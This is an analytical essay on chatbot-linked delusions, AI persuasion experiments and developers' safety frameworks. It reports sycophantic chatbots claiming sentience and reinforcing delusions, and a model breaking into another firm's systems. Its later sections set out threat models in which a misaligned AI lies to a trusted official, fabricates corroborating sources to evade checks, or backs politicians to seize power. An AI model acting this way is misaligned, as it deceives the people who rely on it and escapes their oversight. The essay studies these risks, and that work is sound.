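Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for excessive agreement, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. GPT-4o may have caused the excess, but chatbot use was also growing and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it.

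For 61% of the 28 patients, this was their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. Age could also explain some of the pattern, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood and young adults use chatbots heavily.

In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said that after reading the news he had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt did notice an increase, so they searched the records. Both experiences are compatible with a real but rare problem.

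Developers can see far more conversations than any hospital can. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI data in which more than a million ChatGPT users showed signs of severe mental distress. That figure covers much more than delusions, and a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many who were distressed even if it harmed none of them.

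### Three explanations

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it might strengthen one that was already forming. Chatbots may also have no effect, and people who are becoming ill may just use them more. Patients have long built new technology into their delusions. A 1919 paper describes people with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. At Vanderbilt, another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it.

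If someone had delusions before using a chatbot heavily, the chatbot did not start them. If the delusions were noticed only after heavy use began, they may still have started earlier, because psychosis often develops gradually and the first signs are easy to miss.

Population-wide trends would also help show how chatbots are related to delusions. If chatbots create delusions in healthy people, first episodes of psychosis should become more common as chatbot use spreads, especially in the groups that use them most. If chatbots only strengthen existing delusions, the number of people who fall ill might stay the same while their illnesses become longer or harder to treat. If ill people just use chatbots more, neither the number of people who fall ill nor the severity of their illnesses should change, although more delusions would be about AI.

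Developers could run the strongest test of whether more agreeable chatbots make delusions more common. They often give a new version of a chatbot to some users before others. If they chose those users at random, they could compare how many people showed signs of delusion after months with a more or less agreeable version, and differences in who uses chatbots would not affect the result.

For now, the evidence best supports the view that chatbots strengthen delusions in people who are already vulnerable. In the Vanderbilt data, amplifier cases outnumber catalyst cases by six to one. Hamilton Morrin's review of 20 press reports, described in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, reached a similar view and found it unclear whether chatbots could cause psychosis in people with no earlier vulnerability. The two explanations can also overlap. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)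 psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that delusions arise when a vulnerable person meets a chatbot that flatters them and makes things up. If so, neither the vulnerability nor the chatbot would have been enough alone.

### What the conversations contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Many of the participants came from a support group. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

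The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or affirmed the user. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to do the same in the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply it was sentient.

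These figures describe conversations that went badly. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots as much and stayed well. The study therefore cannot show whether flattery caused the delusions or how often heavy use leads to them.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from the same number of people, collected largely from the same support group, to test whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. In the statistical model, each message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. The model fitted the data much better when it included influence from chatbots on users than when it included only influence from users on chatbots.

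Users had a stronger immediate influence on chatbots than chatbots had on them, but the users' influence faded faster. By the model's estimates, 22% of a user's influence on the chatbot remained after one turn, compared with 42% of the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall, and a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

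This is only limited evidence of influence. The statistical model tests whether a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, and anything that affects both, such as a long discussion of one strange topic, could produce the same pattern. The labelling could also exaggerate the link. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so it might have judged a user's ambiguous remark delusional because the chatbot had just written something delusional. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot prove causation, and they consider it unethical to test for it by deliberately provoking delusions.

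In the logs, the change often appears gradual. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* likewise describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

### Agreeing with users and leading them

A chatbot that agrees with its users strengthens whatever they already believe. It might make one man surer that he has disproved Einstein and another surer that his neighbours are spying on him. Experiments with AI persuaders instead measure how well a chatbot can move people to the same conclusion, whatever they believed at the start. A chatbot could be very good at reinforcing delusions without being much good at this kind of persuasion.

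Sycophancy is common enough to explain many of the reported cases. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages that expressed psychotic ideas. But in 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and all 19 users came to treat it as sentient. The chatbots may therefore have introduced this belief rather than only agreeing with it, although nobody had instructed them to spread it. People with this belief may also have been more likely to join the support group.

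In one lawsuit, lawyers for the family of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). The complete chat log would be the best evidence of whether ChatGPT led him, because it would show who introduced each idea.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

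On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions, and misled users about the risks. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, suicide and violence.

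OpenAI replied that it already has protections for young people and will keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, conceded that "no system is perfect", according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The company also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). This is an average, so a few teenagers might still spend hours a day on it.

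Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all of the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that the current version is not clearly safer. The allegations remain unproven, and even a ruling against OpenAI might not settle what causes delusions, because the states are suing under consumer protection laws. A court could decide that the company misled its customers without deciding whether ChatGPT made anyone ill.

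### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested deliberate persuasion by AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a "delta" to comments that change their view. According to their summary of the study, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that remained after excluding posts users had since deleted.

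The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. For personalised comments, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had written on Reddit. Generic comments used only the post itself. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
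|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made little difference, as in the British experiments on 707 political issues. The personalised comments succeeded more often than those of about 99% of regular human commenters.

The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between the three kinds of AI comment, because the researchers did not randomise whether a post received a comment from a human or an AI. The human figure includes hasty remarks, while the AI system wrote 16 drafts of each comment and posted the one that another model judged best. Deleted posts made up 55% of the total, and the people who deleted them may have changed their minds more or less easily than those who did not.

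People on this forum have also asked others to change their minds, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. A delta can mark a slight change of mind as well as a complete one, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. The results do show that AI can argue effectively in a real forum, where users never said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment for harmful content. But when the researchers revealed the experiment, the forum's moderators objected that nobody had consented to take part and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts had also used invented personal histories, including that of a trauma counsellor. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the full study. The invented histories are an ethical problem,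 and they also make the results harder to interpret, because readers may have been responding to false testimony as much as to good arguments.

### Political influence that nobody intends

A chatbot might also change the political views of someone who only wants help with homework or a summary of the news. It could leave out certain facts or describe one side more favourably, much as a partisan news channel does through its choice of stories. There is little direct evidence of this, because most experiments instruct the AI to take a position.

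*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes somewhat closer. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in the United States had a political conversation with a chatbot that represented either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarisation fell when the chatbot unexpectedly disagreed while representing their own party or agreed while representing the other. This suggests that the effect of agreement depends on whom it seems to come from. But the researchers assigned the chatbot's role, so the experiment does not show what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot for their own purposes.

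Researchers could miss such an influence if they looked only at average opinion. Suppose half of a chatbot's users average 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy and the other half average 70. If the chatbot agrees with everyone and moves each group 3 points further from the middle, the groups end up at 27 and 73. The average is still 50, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 46. A chatbot that favoured one side would instead move both groups in the same direction, which would change the average.

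Researchers could test for either pattern by randomly assigning people to use different chatbots for several months and asking them about politics in a separate survey, much as Broockman and Kalla did with television news. They would need many participants, because a 1-point effect would be hard to detect in a few hundred people but could matter in a close election if millions used the same chatbot.

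## The argument over much stronger AI persuasion

In a text chat, AI can already move people's opinions on a policy further than champion debaters can, although most of the effect fades within months. Some people expect later systems to be far more persuasive. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) cites a prediction by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. This ability is usually called "superpersuasion", and much of the disagreement about it comes from people using the word for different things.

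### What superpersuasion could mean

Clark (2026) used the word in an *Import AI 462* headline about the experiments in which AI beat human experts in single conversations. Other people have cult leaders in mind, and some include bribery, blackmail and drugs, which can control what people do without changing what they believe. Even without those methods, the word covers at least three claims. AI might slightly shift the opinions of millions of people, it might convert targeted individuals, or people might come to believe AI as they would a trusted adviser.

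The experiments with AI persuaders are most informative about small shifts in opinion across a population. Suppose a fifth of voters each had one conversation as persuasive as those in the contest with human experts, where 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If nobody else changed, average opinion ten months later would have moved by 0.2 × 1.9, or about 0.4 points. That could decide a close referendum, but otherwise few people would notice it. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown, but argues that there is reason to worry even if AI is only about as persuasive as people.

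Average effects are much weaker evidence about whether AI could convert a chosen person. The relevant evidence comes from the histories of converts, from cults, and from people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. These cases show that some people change drastically, but they don't show that a persuader could choose which people. The known cases of chatbot-related psychosis are also rare. Someone who wanted a few devoted followers could wait for susceptible people to appear among millions of users, but that strategy wouldn't work for converting a particular minister.

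A trusted AI adviser may not need to win arguments, because people take its word as they would a doctor's. Experiments with AI persuaders hardly test this, since participants talk to an unfamiliar persuader that argues for one side. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came somewhat closer by testing chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. More than half of the shoppers chose a sponsored product even when told beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, as 41% chose a sponsored product when the researchers told it to hide its aim.

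The chatbots influenced which product people picked but did not significantly increase sales, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Picking the wrong product also has minor consequences, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether people would follow a chatbot's advice on how to vote.

### Early arguments for concern

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, made one of the early cases for concern in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes did not think that anyone had found an easy way to change people's minds quickly. Only about 5% of Americans had switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and people presumably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers. But human persuaders have little time; a canvasser may get ten minutes with a voter. An AI companion could spend as much time with each user over the years as a spouse does,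 so it might have a large influence even if it argued no better than a person.

Barnes defined three kinds of persuasive AI and estimated how likely each was to become technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Each definition requires the AI to succeed with about half of the people who try it.

| Kind of AI | What would count as success | Barnes's probability |
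|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Someone who knows the AI may lie and fake videos still trusts it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, the AI affects someone's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | The AI is so reliable on things people can check that they also rely on it for things they can't, and let it filter their news | 30% |

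Barnes called these numbers "very made-up". The definitions are more useful because none of them requires an irresistible argument. An AI can keep its influence if people return to it before their trust fades.

Barnes also calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which they could report their opinions. The reward model in the experiments on 707 issues learned from about 56,000 chats, roughly one five-hundredth as many. Nobody has shown how much more persuasive the extra data would make an AI. As Barnes pointed out, such training would reward the AI for the opinions people report straight after a chat, which may not last or affect what they do.

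Small improvements could still matter to a movement whose recruits recruit others. If better tools made each member 10% more successful at recruiting, then after ten rounds the movement would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as large as without them. Barnes worried that people would respond by letting their children hear only from AI that shared their beliefs, leaving groups less able to cooperate or learn from one another.

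### Politicians and other chosen targets

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI with no more political skill than Lenin or Napoleon could help a sympathetic politician take control of a country, as they did. The essay accepts that such leaders needed some luck and that most people with their ambitions fail, but it proposes that an AI could back many politicians and concentrate on those who made progress. It describes the heads of AI companies as obvious early targets, because they already expect good things from AI and people tend to favour what they helped to create.

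Backing many politicians would also make the AI more likely to be caught. If each politician had a 2% chance of taking power and a 5% chance of exposing the plan, backing 50 of them would give a 64% chance that at least one succeeded, but a 92% chance that at least one exposed it. Exposure might come too late or fail to stop the others, but an AI that needed secrecy could not rely simply on backing more politicians.

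The essay also treats delusions among chatbot users as evidence that AI can manipulate people into acting against their own interests. It concedes that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that more capable models will affect healthier people too. So far, the evidence better supports the view that chatbots strengthen delusions in vulnerable people, which is different from leading a healthy person to a conclusion someone else chose.

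*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that persuades a dictator to further the AI's goals in exchange for technology or political advantages. This would be more like a bargain, since the dictator would not have to change any beliefs. The example also shows why influencing one powerful person can matter more than slightly shifting public opinion.

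### Trust that an AI has earned

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that people will usually have good reason to believe a persuasive AI, so they are wrong to imagine it as a salesman. Its main example is a busy politician whose AI has often given surprising advice that turned out to be right. When the politician ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then falsely says that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A think tank's report and emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but they come from the same AI. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's earlier, true ones.

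The politician in this story is not especially gullible. Trusting a source that is usually right leads to better decisions, and officials who check everything may fall behind rivals who don't. Governments are also adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. According to the essay, AI is likely to convince most people of claims that are surprising but possible, though not of obvious absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3.

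The weakness in the politician's reasoning is that a track record measures how often the AI is right on average. If 95 of its last 100 surprising claims were true, giving the next one a 95% chance of being true is sensible only if the AI has no special reason to lie about it. An AI that was honest until a lie became valuable would have as good a record as one that was always honest.

Occasional checks could still limit how often such an AI lied. Suppose officials independently check 5% of what it tells them. A single lie would have a 95% chance of escaping a check, but the chance that 20 lies would all escape is only 36%. If the AI told the same lie to 100 officials, there would be only a 0.6% chance that none of them checked it. An AI that relied on trust could therefore deceive one person once much more easily than a whole government.

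This calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that other people believe whoever discovers the lie. In the story about the politician, the AI had influenced the sources that might have exposed it. An AI could also mislead people using only true facts by choosing which ones to present, much as partisan news channels do. Checking each fact would not reveal this. The essay suggests using several AIs with conflicting goals to check one another, but says this probably would not always work.

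People do not seem good at noticing false claims without help. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

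### How well human defences work

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think, because they are sceptical of claims that contradict what they already believe, especially from unfamiliar sources. He concludes that most propaganda, advertising and missionary work has had little effect. Field experiments fit this view, since campaign contact hardly changed whom Americans voted for in general elections.

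Experiments with AI show that such scepticism is not enough to prevent short-term changes in belief. Most of the effect had gone by the follow-up, though, so Mercier may still be right about lasting changes. People may also judge strangers partly by whether they seem knowledgeable, patient and free of any personal stake, and a chatbot can easily seem all three.

Mercier's argument is much weaker when the persuader is a trusted adviser. If people judge sources by how reliable they have been, we would expect them to be wary of strangers but to believe an AI that has given them good advice for years.

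Evolution might also have left AI little room to improve on people. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader argued that AI should surpass humans later at persuasion than at mathematics, because humans evolved to persuade each other but not to do mathematics. AI has since been more persuasive than experts in text, though partly because it can write so much so quickly. Another commenter noted that Charles Manson controlled followers with drugs and power games as well as words. A third replied that an AI could recruit a charismatic person to do what it could not.

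Limited attention is a better objection to mass persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is. They paid the participants in their own study, whose conversations with chatbots about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so this objection applies more to political campaigns than to the companies that run those chatbots.

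### Rival messages and societies that adapt

If both sides of a campaign use equally persuasive AI, the effects may partly cancel out, but only if people hear from both sides. If conservatives used one chatbot and liberals another, each chatbot could move its users further from the middle. Cheap AI could help small charities compete with richer rivals, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that it could also give more power to AI developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

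Societies also respond to new ways of influencing people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's argument that power is a kind of efficient market, in which people notice anyone who gains an unusual advantage and push back. People can become suspicious as soon as something strange happens, whereas software with a security flaw stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it. The essay answers that societies have often failed to stop skilled revolutionaries in a crisis, and that AI may cause one by putting many people out of work.

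Some evidence suggests that people can learn to resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly gave some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI that tried to change their views. In one experiment, they also told a third group about that AI's particular motives. The warning helped protect people. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Besides showing who wrote a message, as a label does, a warning may remind people to ask why it was written.

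These defences may work less well against private conversations than against broadcasts. When a television channel makes a misleading claim, rivals and journalists can hear it and reply. If a chatbot makes the same claim in a million private chats, perhaps only the company that runs it could see the pattern. People could share their conversations or run tests, but they would first have to suspect something. The objection that societies adapt is therefore more convincing for crude campaigns that many people notice than for a quiet bias in a product people like.

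### What repeated conversations might add up to

Unlike films and broadcasts, an AI can answer a person's objections and remember what they said last week. Conversations with an AI were more persuasive than its written messages, so answering objections helps to some extent. Personal information has added little in political conversations so far, but those systems had only a few facts about each person, while an AI companion might have years of private details. Repetition could matter most, but experiments with a single conversation cannot measure its effect.

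Suppose that the average effect in the contest with human experts fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, losing the same percentage every month. If r is the share that remains after one month, then

12.9 × r¹⁰ = 1.9

This gives r = 0.826, so people lose about 17% of the remaining effect each month. Now suppose that they have a similar conversation every month. If each conversation adds another 12.9 points and the effects simply add up, the total just after a conversation approaches

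12.9 × (1 + r + r² + ...) = 12.9 / (1 − r) ≈ 74 points

If each new conversation only restores what has faded since the last one, the effect falls to 10.7 points before each new conversation and never rises above 12.9.

The 74-point figure is impossible for anyone who starts in the middle of a 0 to 100 scale, because only 50 points remain in either direction. A more plausible assumption is that each conversation covers a fixed share of the remaining distance. For someone who starts at 50, the first conversation covers 12.9 of the 50 points, or about 26%. If every later conversation also covers 26% of the remaining distance, the effect levels off at about 33 points.

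| What each monthly conversation does | Effect just after a conversation, in the long run (points) |
|---|---|
| Restores the effect of the last one | 13 |
| Covers 26% of the remaining distance | 33 |
| Adds another 12.9 points | 74 |

The same single-conversation result is therefore compatible with anything from a modest continuing influence to a near-complete reversal of opinion.

A second conversation might add little if the AI has already used its best facts. In the contest, doubling the number of claims added about 1.3 points, so a second conversation that worked like a longer version of the first would add far less than 12.9 points. But people may have forgotten many of the facts by then, and repeating them could restore some of the effect.

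The rate of fading is also unlikely to be constant. In the experiments on 707 issues, GPT-4o's effect fell by about 60% in the first month. If the 12.9 points fell by the same share in the first month and then slowly to 1.9, monthly conversations whose effects added up would produce about 48 points after a year, compared with 67 under constant fading. In the long run, it matters more whether the effect keeps fading after ten months. If the last 1.9 points from each conversation never faded, twelve monthly conversations would leave a permanent effect of 23 points.

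How quickly persuasion fades may also depend on the subject. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a single conversation changed people's moral judgements and that the effect was still present two weeks later. Two weeks is too short to show that changes in moral views fade more slowly than changes in policy opinions.

There is little direct evidence on repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 770 Italian adults who each talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks about one topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After every conversation, they rated how far it had changed their opinion. The study had no control group that skipped the conversations, so the data cannot show how much the AI changed people's views. Self-reports of change are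 also unreliable, and the final sample includes only people who completed all four sessions, who may have been more interested or more agreeable than those who dropped out.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to have one, three or twelve conversations with an AI on the same issue, then question them all several months after their last conversation. It would also need a comparison group that talked to the AI equally often about something else. Studies of long exposure to television suggest that repetition can matter, but viewers choose when to watch and cannot converse with a channel, so these studies are an imperfect guide to the effects of an AI.

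### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions they will take if a model reaches them. The first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked persuasion, and its highest threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. That is a very demanding standard. Even the AI that beat champion debaters failed to win over about half of the people who opposed a policy, and supporting a policy in a survey is much easier than acting against one's own interests.

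The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

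In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The immediate concerns were about cybersecurity, after one of OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems and a second model approached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

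OpenAI also publishes guidelines for how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is a core value in the October 2026 version, and models should help users make their own decisions. These guidelines apply to everyday conversations that a threshold for severe harm would miss, but OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow them.

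Google moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how many points of change, or how many people affected, would count as substantial. It recommends fairly strong protection against such a model being stolen, but not measures that would greatly slow innovation, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

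Google DeepMind (2026) has tested manipulation by randomly assigning people to an AI or to a comparison group without one, then measuring their attitudes and behaviour. It measures how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The threshold covers changes "over the course of interactions", so a model could reach it after many conversations even if it has little effect in one.
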